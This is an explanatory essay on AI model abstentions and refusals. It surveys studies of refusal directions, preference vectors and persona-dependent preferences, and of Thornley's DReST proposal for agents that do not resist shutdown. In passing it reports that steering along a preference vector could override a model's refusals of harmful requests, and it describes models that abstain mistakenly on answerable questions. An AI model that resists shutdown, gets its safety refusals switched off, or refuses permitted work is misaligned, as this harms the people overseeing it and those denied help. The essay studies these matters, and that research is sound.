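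Wang and colleagues also argue that developers didn't train many of these preferences on purpose. At the same output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, although customers often want AI to do tedious work. The models also preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of reflective essay they write when they can choose any topic. Developers seem unlikely to have intended either preference, but training for one purpose can have side effects. The study also had no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether the preferences come from the original training text or from post-training.

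### What indecision between tasks would look like

Suppose a model is offered two tasks, sorting 40 words into alphabetical order and writing four metaphors. It does either one when the only alternative is doing nothing, but when both are available it picks arbitrarily or does neither, just as Schelling, choosing between two encyclopedias, bought neither. The researcher checks that the model prefers sorting 35 words to sorting 40, then cuts the list to 35 and offers both tasks again. If the model is no closer to a decision, the tasks are probably incomparable for it.

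| Attitude to the two tasks | One task or nothing | Both tasks, with "neither" allowed | After the list is cut to 35 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to both | nothing | neither | neither, unless the aversion to sorting was slight |
| Prefers metaphors | does the task | metaphors | metaphors, unless the preference was slight |
| Indifferent | does the task | arbitrary pick | sorting |
| Finds them incomparable | does the task | arbitrary pick or neither | arbitrary pick or neither |

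The results so far mostly resemble the first two rows. Opus 4 ranked most harmful tasks below doing nothing and most useful tasks above it. But Anthropic offered the options in pairs, so Opus 4 never chose among two tasks and an opt-out. The models in Wang and colleagues' study could not decline or report a tie. Its comparisons of short and long lists could supply the small improvements, although one list was always twice as long as the other.

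Forced choice can also misrepresent the preferences of a model that expects to refuse later. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to choose between a change in their own treatment and preventing harm to a user. Opus 5 reasoned that it could safely choose the change because it would refuse to cause the harm anyway. Anthropic then rewrote the prompt to make clear that the harm would not be avoided by default. Without that correction, a researcher could have concluded that Opus 5 cared more about its own treatment than about harm to users. Similarly, a model might pick a harmful task over a tedious one because it intends to do neither, and a researcher who recorded only its choice would wrongly conclude that it preferred the harmful task.

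## Whether safety refusals and knowledge refusals share a mechanism

Most abstentions suggest a reason, such as missing knowledge for "I don't know" or a rule for "I can't help with that." But training could give a model one general habit of declining and let it add the reason afterward. If so, "I don't know" would be weak evidence that the model lacks a belief.

The reasons models give for refusing depend partly on the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 70 percent of refusals cited ethics, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited policy and 1 percent cited inability. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics 92 percent of the time, while GPT-4o gave no reason 92 percent of the time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia text, questions their reasons for refusing. GPT-4.1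 apparently cited length for some refusals, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

Researchers can look for the causes more directly in the internal processing of models whose weights are public.

### How researchers find a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each word or part of a word is a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers who study refusal usually read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply.

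Researchers compute a *direction* by averaging the activations for prompts that the model should decline and subtracting the average for prompts that it should answer. Suppose that activations had only two numbers. If the averages were (3, 5) for questions beyond the model's knowledge and (1, 4) for similar questions it could answer, the knowledge direction would be (2, 1). If the averages were (4, 6) for harmful requests and (3, 4) for harmless ones, the safety direction would be (1, 2).

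Cosine similarity measures how well two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), that is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(√5 × √5), or 0.8. With thousands of numbers instead of two, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

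A direction captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful requests were all about chemistry and the harmless ones all about cooking, the safety direction would partly represent the difference in subject.

### Four prompts that differ in one detail

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by using closely matched prompts in sets of four. In one set, asking how to find the phone number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel, should lead to a knowledge refusal, while asking for the number of Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building, should lead to a safety refusal. The two controls, which a model should answer, ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

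The study covered Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined its first two prompts and answered both of its controls, which left 213 sets.

The knowledge and safety directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their alignment ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. Son and colleagues also calculated each direction's alignment with the one midway between them, and got 0.92 to 0.95. These higher values follow from the first alignment alone. Even two directions at right angles, with an alignment of 0, would each score 0.71.

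They then trained simple classifiers to tell declined prompts from controls by their activations. At the layer with the best alignment, classifiers trained on safety prompts correctly classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge prompts, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifiers trained on knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety prompts, although they scored about 95 percent on knowledge prompts.

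Son and colleagues conclude that both kinds of refusal begin with a shared signal by which the model "commits" to refusing, and that later layers "specify" whether the reply will mention missing information or a rule. Safety refusals depend more on the shared signal, which would explain why the safety classifiers carry over better. The component specific to knowledge refusals separated the two kinds sharply only in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into words, the shared one favored words such as "sorry" and "regret." The difference between the two directions contrasted words such as "presently" with "illegal" and "privacy."

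Safety training may encourage models to begin a refusal before working out the reason, since they can learn to open every refusal with the same apology. *Refuse without Refusal* divides the replies used in such training into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. The stock statements led models to rely on superficial cues, while training on the explanations alone reduced mistaken refusals and kept the models about as safe.

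However, the shared signal may reflect the content of the prompts more than a decision to refuse. In the phone example, both declined prompts name an individual and both controls name an institution. Son and colleagues also chose topics in which refusals arise naturally, such as private data, forged documents and malware. A model might decline to look up Zane Carter's number for privacy reasons, and replacing Carter with a library removes both the privacy concern and the missing knowledge. The researchers checked that every model declined, but not that it declined for the intended reason.

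Sensitive content could also explain the asymmetry between the classifiers. A safety classifier could detect the sensitive request in both kinds of prompt, while a knowledge classifier could rely on invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain. Applying the safety classifier to harmless trivia about invented novels would be a good test. If it still predicted a refusal, sensitive content would be a poor explanation.

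The evidence that the grounds come later is also weaker than it looks. The classifiers transferred unequally between the two kinds of refusal from the early layers onward, so the activations already differed in those layers. Son and colleagues also did not adjust for the size of the activations when they measured the late separation. Activations often grow toward the end of a model, which would make a steady difference seem to increase.

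### Why other studies find less overlap

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three causes of abstention, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They took the causes from Wen and colleagues' survey and wrote pairs of prompts for each. For ambiguity, they paired "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which could refer to more than one film, with a version that specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel. For safety, they paired a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one on planning a week's meals.

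The knowledge and safety directions had an alignment of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for ambiguity and knowledge and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. These values are low, but random directions in the same model had alignments within about 0.02 of zero, so some overlap is likely.

The choice of layers could partly explain the gap between 0.19 and Son and colleagues' figures. Son and colleagues compared directions at the same layer and reported the best one. Itai and colleagues compared the directions that affected abstention most, which came from layer 19 for knowledge, layer 17 for safety and layer 20 for ambiguity. A model may represent the same information differently in different layers, which would lower the alignment.

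But differences in layers or models are unlikely to explain most of the gap. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared knowledge and safety directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of Son and colleagues' models, and found a maximum alignment of only 0.18. Aaliyan also tested Gemma-2-9B, which Son and colleagues had used.

| Study | Model | Layers compared | Alignment of knowledge and safety |
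|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | same layer, best of all | 0.79 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | same layer, best of all | 0.18 |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | same layer, best of all | 0.71 |
| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | main safety layer | 0.12 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | layers 19 and 17 | 0.19 |

The prompts are therefore the most likely reason the results differ. Son and colleagues matched the knowledge prompts to the safety prompts, so a prompt of either kind might ask for a phone number. Itai and colleagues matched prompts only within each pair, so their knowledge direction comes from trivia questions and their safety direction from instructions. Differences in subject and style could hide a shared refusal signal in Itai and colleagues' data, while sensitive topics could exaggerate one in Son and colleagues' data.

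The choice of prompts probably matters as well. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all the models had declined. Itai and colleagues included questions that Qwen3-4B answered when it should have abstained. For example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, it confidently gave a year instead of asking which bill the user meant. A direction based partly on such questions reflects a defect in the question more than a tendency to decline. If refusals share a signal that is absent when the model wrongly answers, including those questions would lower the alignment.

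Son and colleagues repeated their analysis on 125 matched prompt sets based on an existing safety benchmark, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The alignment was 0.76, so their result doesn't depend on one collection of prompts. They could measure how much selection contributes to the alignment by recalculating it with the sets they discarded because some model had answered.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found values between these extremes. They combined directions for passages that lack the answer, math problems with no solution and questions with false premises. The combined direction's alignment with the safety direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across models. The three original directions had alignments of only 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, so "unable to answer" doesn't correspond to a single direction even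 when safety refusals are set aside.

The measured similarity between refusal directions also depends on the baseline used to compute them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete requests, and found typical alignments of 0.4 to 0.6. For most categories, they computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for the same set of harmless prompts from the average for that category. Sharing a baseline makes the directions more similar even if the categories have nothing in common. If two refusal averages and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart and have an alignment of 0.5.

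Joad and colleagues found better evidence for a shared core by splitting activations into features, smaller patterns that often correspond to recognizable ideas. Many of the features that were active more often on refused prompts than on harmless ones appeared in several categories of refusal, while others were specific to one. The directions for the safety and policy categories were also more similar to one another than to those for categories such as incomplete requests. Across these studies, changing a model's activity along one refusal direction often changed other kinds of refusal too, though Aaliyan found little effect on knowledge refusals.

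### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, tracing particular replies back through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognize the name and apologized that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball." Haiku therefore didn't need a special signal of ignorance to decline the Batkin question, because no features for a known person or answer turned off the default.

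This default seems to come from post-training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball."

A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The features for known people and answers were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they inhibited the abstention. A model might also make the opposite mistake and decline to state a fact it knows about an obscure person because it doesn't recognize the name.

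This affects whether the abstention counts as suspended judgment, which according to Guilielmo requires a completed examination of the question. If an unfamiliar name leaves the default in place before the model has searched for an answer, the abstention is closer to a mere lack of opinion. But a search that finds nothing could produce the same activity, and the Batkin example does not show which happened.

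Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for specific dangers generally fed into features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. Both safety and knowledge refusals could begin with "I apologize," but the safety refusal depended on these features being active, while the knowledge refusal depended on something missing.

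In these examples, the reason for declining comes before the decision to decline, the reverse of the order Son and colleagues describe. The two accounts could be compatible if separate signals for ignorance and danger feed into a common signal for declining, and later layers reuse the original signals to word the reason.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They applied it to a simplified copy of the model, and they think the features in the Batkin example capture only part of the mechanism. Haiku is a 2024 model, so newer models may decline to answer in other ways.

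### A late turn toward abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a model answers a question it should decline. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. They did not study safety refusals.

Just before a model replies, it assigns a score to every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure." A positive result means the model leans toward answering. About 98 percent of the time, this measure matched what the model then did.

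Each component of the model adds to the result or subtracts from it. If earlier components add 5 points and later ones subtract 3, the result is 2 and the model answers, even though some components favored abstaining. The researchers found that a small group of components, typically about 5 percent of them, most influenced the choice. Those favoring an answer tended to come earlier, and those favoring abstention were often too weak to reverse the lean toward answering. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

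Even when models correctly abstained, the contributions favored answering through about the first 80 percent of the layers. This is hard to reconcile with a commitment to refuse in the first half of the model. But Nguyen and colleagues measured only effects on the words the model was about to write, while Son and colleagues compared activations, which can contain information that has not yet affected the output. An early signal that something is wrong with the prompt, which is weaker than a commitment to refuse, would fit both results if later components determine whether the model declines.

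### Whether to believe the stated reason

If a model first decided to refuse and then looked for a reason, its explanation could easily be wrong. The evidence that models do this is weak. A lack of knowledge and a dangerous request seem to affect different features in Haiku, and in the models Son and colleagues studied, activations for safety refusals and knowledge refusals already differed in early layers. When only one of these reasons for refusing applies, the model probably gives the right kind of reason.

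The reason a model gives for declining is less reliable when both safety and ignorance could explain the refusal. Suppose a user asks for a singer's home address and a model replies, "I don't have that information." This may be true, or it may be a polite way of protecting the singer's privacy. If safety and ignorance feed a common signal for declining, the model could cite ignorance even when privacy contributed more.

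A researcher could compare a model's claim not to know a singer's home address with its answers to equally obscure but harmless questions, such as the address of the singer's first school. If the model says it doesn't know far more often for homes than for schools, privacy must be causing many of those replies. The questions would have to be equally hard, which the researcher could check with a version of the model that has had no refusal training.

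### Looking for missing belief inside the model

When a model declines to give a singer's address and says it doesn't know it, an internal signal of missing knowledge could help show whether that is true. A strong signal would make the claim more credible. If the signal were weak, the model might be withholding the address. This evidence might not settle what the model believes, but it would not depend on the model's own explanation.

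Current signals measure several different things. In Haiku, the known-person features partly reflect familiarity with a name. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components they had found. It classified questions as answerable or not with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent for the models' own tendencies, and cut mistaken abstentions from 32 to 13 percent of answerable questions. But a question can be answerable without the model knowing the answer, and an abstention can express a settled belief that there is no answer, as "Unknown" can in a logic problem.

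One could also predict whether the model's answer would be correct. In Benedikt Wagner's tests, internal activity predicted this with scores of about 0.6 in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and 0.80 to 0.88 in models with 7 to 8 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Such predictions are useful for avoiding errors, but correctness is the wrong target for finding missing beliefs. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia still has a belief about the capital, though a false one.

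Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, and it scored only 0.59. Once they had accounted for the model's confidence, the classifier's predictions were no better than chance at predicting abstention. The model's abstentions seem to have followed its confidence, with no further information about whether its answers were right, as one would expect if the abstentions reflected weak belief.

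A researcher could develop a measure of confidence on questions that a model answers, then apply it to questions that the model declines. High confidence during a refusal would suggest that the model had an answer. Low confidence would be harder to interpret, because a model that detects a forbidden topic early may never retrieve an answer it could have given. Lim and colleagues' results also suggest that a signal found with one kind of unanswerable question could fail to detect another kind.

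None of these studies tests for imprecise credence or incomparability. Their prompts contain invented names, missing details, false premises or harmful requests, but none asks the model to judge mixed evidence or choose between competing values. A precise credence of 0.5 and an imprecise one of 0.2 to 0.8 could both be measured as low confidence.

Researchers could also use matched prompts to study incomparability. They could use the sweetening test to find pairs of charities that a model treats as incomparable, and match them with pairs between which it is indifferent. If activations differed consistently between the two groups, and the same difference also appeared with new subjects such as jobs or apartments, that would be some evidence that the model represents incomparability differently from indifference.

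## Whether a trained abstention can be the model's own choice

Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "I can't choose between these" whenever a user asks it to rank charities. The reply could be the model's own choice, or just something the developer made it write. Whether the model lacks a preference is a separate question. For example, a judge who chooses to step aside from a friend's trial may still be sure that the friend is guilty.

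### Refusal as a gag order

When a court forbids a witness to discuss a case, the witness's "no comment" is not a sign of indecision. Refusal training might work in the same way. If so, the model produces the words the developer rewards, whatever it would otherwise have chosen, and a researcher should drop these replies from the data. Some results fit this view well. For example, Rath's small model learned to choose "Cannot be determined" on questions it could answer.

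Dropping abstentions can make the remaining data misleading. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 choices between charities and picks the one that saves more lives in 36 of the other 40. Without the abstentions, it seems to favor saving more lives 90 percent of the time. If it declined the 60 because it had no preference, it favors saving more lives in only 36 percent of the choices.

The comparison also suggests a test, because a witness silenced only by a gag order won't start talking when their opinion changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a simple program to predict from its activations how strongly it favored each task. This gave them a direction in the activations, which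 they call the preference vector. Pushing the model's activations along this direction could override its refusals of harmful requests, so the refusals may depend on how favorably the model represents a task. However, the push could also have suppressed the refusals directly.

Comparing refusal training to a gag order also assumes that the model already had a view to suppress. Before post-training, a model continues whatever text it receives, and can argue for malaria nets in one document and eye surgery in the next, so it is hard to find a preference that refusal training could cover up. The comparison works better when a developer first trains a model to give opinions and later trains it to withhold them.

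### Libraries and agents

A more radical skeptic would deny that models choose anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and call their version of it bibliotechnism. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him only because its author did. On this view, a model's text gets its meaning from human writing in a similar way. This can be true even of new sentences. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama", the result is false and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful, and its words and grammar still come from people.

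On this view, "I can't choose between these" is like a notice the developer has posted in a library. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* is even more skeptical, arguing in part that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. Either position would justify not treating the reply as evidence of the model's preferences. But a library has no opinion for a notice to hide, so a skeptic of this kind can't also say that refusals conceal the model's real preferences.

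Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism has trouble explaining new names. Suppose a model designs a card game, calls it Trindle, and later answers questions about Trindle's rules. The name can't get its reference from earlier writing about the game, because there is none. An intention to refer to the game would explain the model's answers more simply. Interpretationists believe that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behavior. If they are right, such cases are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

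Interpretationists don't require these attitudes to have any particular origin. On their view, if a wish to stay out of such comparisons best explains a model's replies about charities, its answers to follow-up questions and its conduct in other tasks, then the model has that wish, even if post-training put it there. An origin in training may even strengthen the case that a model has such attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some theories of representation require a selection process such as evolution to have shaped a state to carry information, and that the training of language models meets this condition. They are less sure that models have desires, which they think depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

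The usual objection to interpretationism is that it makes attitudes too easy to have. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. A vending machine that returns bent coins, for example, behaves as if it wanted good ones. Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationism could give very simple creatures attitudes, and stress that it doesn't require those creatures to be conscious or intelligent.

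An interpretationist could reply that a description of the coin slot predicts everything the vending machine does, so attributing a desire to the machine explains nothing more. By the same reasoning, some trained abstentions would not count as the model's own choice. If a model writes "I can't choose between these" even when one of the charities is a proven fraud, a rule about which prompts trigger that sentence probably explains the output better than any attitude does.

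### Standards for what happens inside

Economists can pay people to report their beliefs accurately. Under one method, the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of *x* in a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. People maximize their expected payment by announcing their actual credence. For example, a person whose credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7, 75 cents for 0.5 and 70 cents for 1.

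Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive money and may not care about it. They also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal beliefs, partly because models did no long-term planning. Behavior now provides more evidence, since researchers can watch models choose tasks and then carry them out. Kalai and colleagues also found that models respond somewhat to scores with no money attached.

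Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation. Roughly, it should tend to mark true claims as true (accuracy), fit the logical relations between claims (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and help to determine what the model writes (use). A representation can meet each standard more or less fully.

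One could adapt these standards to an internal signal of suspended judgment. A model that is undecided about whether nets save more lives than surgery should also be undecided about whether they don't, and the signal should reflect this. The signal should work for job offers as well as charities, and strengthening it should make the model abstain more. Uniformity looks difficult to achieve, because Lim and colleagues' directions for different kinds of unanswerable prompt aligned only weakly. Accuracy is difficult to check for preferences, because researchers have no independent record of which preferences a model lacks.

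In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile and should be grounded in behavior. This seems right for abstentions, because a researcher can label a signal "undecided" only after identifying some cases in which the model is undecided, and would normally identify those cases from the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector combines both kinds of evidence. It came from Gemma's choices, and the program's predictions for new tasks correlated at about 0.87 with the preferences fitted to those choices, and at 0.83 for tasks on subjects that the researchers had left out of training. Raising the activity for one task and lowering it for the other changed how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1 to 99 percent. These percentages count only trials in which Gemma made a choice, but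 refusals stayed near their usual rate, so leaving them out probably made little difference. The same method had no comparable effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the program predicted its preferences more accurately. There is therefore good evidence that the signal carries information about Qwen's preferences, but little evidence that Qwen uses it to choose.

### Measuring confidence when a model can abstain

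Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about statements that a model has a certain level of confidence in an answer, such as 75 percent. Scientists generally mean these statements literally, as claims about the model's credence. Models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if they do, most of these statements could be false, because the methods used to assign confidence levels may not measure credence.

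Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They ask the model for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "True." With the last two methods, the result depends on how the researcher treats abstentions. Suppose a model answers "Uruguay" in 40 of 100 trials and "I don't know" in the other 60. The model's confidence in Uruguay is 100 percent if the researcher drops the abstentions and 40 percent if the researcher counts them against Uruguay. If a model gives a probability of 30 percent to "True," 10 percent to "False" and 60 percent to "can't say," its confidence in "True" is 75 percent without the abstentions and 30 percent with them. Asking for a number avoids this choice, but post-training can shape the number too.

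Dropping the abstentions is reasonable if the model abstains out of a habit unrelated to its confidence, but if it abstains because its confidence is low, dropping them hides what the researcher wants to measure. One solution is to measure confidence before offering the option to abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

Keeling and Street also discuss the worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. A model could likewise learn when a modest expert would say "I don't know." But the expert and the model find different questions hard. A model that only imitated the expert would decline to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, even if it could do so reliably, and would confidently state its own opening hours, though it has none. Questions on which the model's knowledge differs from people's are therefore the best test of whether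 its abstentions reflect its own confidence.

### The character as the chooser

Gilg and colleagues describe another possibility, that the preferences a model displays belong to the *persona*, or character, it adopts. By default, a chatbot writes what a helpful AI assistant would say, but with a different prompt the same network can play a character with opposite preferences. If the assistant character is the one choosing to abstain, refusal training helps to create that character, just as a novelist creates a butler who never discusses his employer's politics. The training doesn't silence the character, because there is no other, more talkative assistant hidden behind it.

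The experiments give this view some support. When Gemma played the assistant, the preference vector scored harmless replies above harmful ones, and the order reversed when Gemma played an evil character. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the program trained on the assistant had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil character's preferences. The actual correlation was 0.24, which is weak but suggests that the two characters share some of the mechanisms for representing what they favor.

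If a single agent with its own preferences were behind all of the characters, programs trained on different characters might have shifted toward that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which is weak evidence against the idea that a refusal conceals the network's own preferences. The characters came mostly from prompts, and when the researchers compared Qwen-3.5-122B's default assistant with a version fine-tuned into a sadist, almost nothing carried over between the two. Such simple programs might also miss a hidden preference.

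The persona view also affects how researchers should test an abstention. If a model declines to rank charities and then ranks them when asked to play a blunt newspaper columnist, the researcher has learned what the columnist would say, but the assistant may have no ranking. A safer test would keep the assistant character and lift only the rule against giving opinions.

But even on the persona view, not every trained abstention is a choice. When Rath's model learned to overuse "Cannot be determined," it seems to have acquired a tic rather than a cautious character, and a character can have tics that aren't choices.

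### Upbringing, professional rules and hypnosis

The argument that an abstention can't be the model's own because training caused it assumes that nobody can own a disposition that someone else instilled. Human cases count against this assumption. An adult whose parents taught her not to gossip is still making a choice when she declines to discuss a neighbor's divorce. A pharmacist who never mentions abortion to customers is following her profession's rule, but she may follow it willingly.

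Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about belief. Evolution favored people who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. So we can't determine how a state works just from what the process that produced it rewarded.

Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man say "I can't choose" whenever anyone mentions two charities. The words are not his choice, even though the pharmacist's rule may have an equally external source. The suggestion bypassed his judgment, nothing he learns about the charities affects it, and it may conflict with what he already wanted.

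Training also bypasses judgment, because it adjusts a model's parameters without giving it reasons. But so does much of early upbringing, since parents don't use arguments to teach a two-year-old to share. A larger difference from hypnosis is that the man already had preferences before he was hypnotized, whereas there may be none to override when post-training first forms the assistant character. The comparison is closer when a developer retrains an existing assistant to decline questions it used to answer. Even then, retraining might change the assistant's preferences as well as its replies.

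### Signs that an abstention is the model's own

If an abstention's origin doesn't settle whether it is the model's own, researchers have to look at what makes the model start or stop abstaining now. One sign that an abstention is the model's own is that it responds to relevant reasons, as the juror Jane's indecision should once the last witness has testified. An abstention that changes for an irrelevant reason is suspect. Moon's fine-tuned OLMo model, for example, mostly stopped abstaining when Moon asked for short replies.

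Sensitivity to the stakes is a less reliable sign that an abstention is the model's own choice. A model that declines to rank charities out of courtesy should rank them if a donor would otherwise give to a fraudulent one. But some people would refuse to choose which of their two children to save, whatever the consequences, and that refusal is fully their own. A researcher should therefore compare how the model responds to the stakes with the reason it gives for declining.

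If a model abstains consistently across different wordings and different ways of leaving a conversation, that helps to rule out accidents of the prompt. But it doesn't show that the abstention is the model's own choice, since a hypnotic suggestion can be perfectly stable, and so can a stock phrase that a developer has trained on thousands of wordings.

Rewarding a model for one sentence of abstention is less likely to make its other choices consistent with that sentence. Suppose a model says it can't compare a charity that provides nets with one that provides eye surgery, but always gives nets nine-tenths of the money when a user asks it to draft a budget. It may be withholding a preference, or the sentence may be a stock phrase. If it also avoids favoring either charity in summaries, budgets and advertisements, a general policy of neutrality or a real lack of preference is a better explanation.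 The abstention could be the model's own choice in either case, and the sweetening test would help distinguish neutrality from a lack of preference.

A researcher could also ask the model whether it endorses its habit of declining, but the training that produced the habit may also have produced the endorsement. Endorsement would be more informative if the model were selective. For example, a researcher could list ten habits that the developer had trained and ask which of them a successor should keep. If the model defended all ten, the researcher would learn little. It would be better evidence if the model defended its neutrality on charities but criticized its habit of refusing questions about medicine, and gave good reasons for both, especially if it also answered medical questions more openly when the prompt allowed it.

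### Training an agent to lack preferences

Developers could also deliberately train a model to lack certain preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed this as a way to keep advanced AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with goals normally has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue them after shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would try to do good work however long it ran, but would not give anything up to run for a longer or shorter time.

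Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They then apply the sweetening test. Suppose an agent always chooses a long run with two coins over a long run with one, but chooses at random between either of these and a short run with one coin. Adding a coin to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer it to the short run, so the short run and the long run with one coin are incomparable for the agent.

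The researchers tested the proposal on simple agents that moved around a small grid. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. With an ordinary reward for collecting coins, the agent would learn to always press the button.

To prevent this, they had the agent play the same grid many times and reduced the reward for lengths that it had already chosen often. They call this reward DReST. In round *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

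*λ*^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *N* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the highest coin value it could collect at that length. The constant *λ* is between 0 and 1 and is set to 0.9. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the discount.

Suppose the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first three rounds. In the fourth round, (*i* − 1)/*k* is 3/2. Another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85, and a short run by 0.9^−1.5, or about 1.17. An agent that always chose the long run would earn under 4 percent of the undiscounted reward by round 64, the last in the series. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal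 probability and then collect as much as possible within the chosen length.

The agents learned roughly this policy. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 on average and collected 90 percent of the available coin value. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and collected 94 percent. In another grid, the researchers made one coin worth up to ten times as much as the other and did not divide by *m*. Average neutrality stayed above 0.5, the score for a split of about 89 to 11.

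This resembles a sweetening test, but the researchers trained new agents for every coin value and every grid. If ten agents each choose at random between the options in a different pair, that doesn't show that any one of them would stay undecided after one option was improved. Thornley and colleagues expected a single agent trained on several grids to stay undecided in that case.

### Results with language models

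Language models provide a better test because one model can answer many different prompts. In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that a language model fine-tuned with DReST had reached almost maximum neutrality. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results. In October they published new experiments with four open models, which reasoned briefly before each answer.

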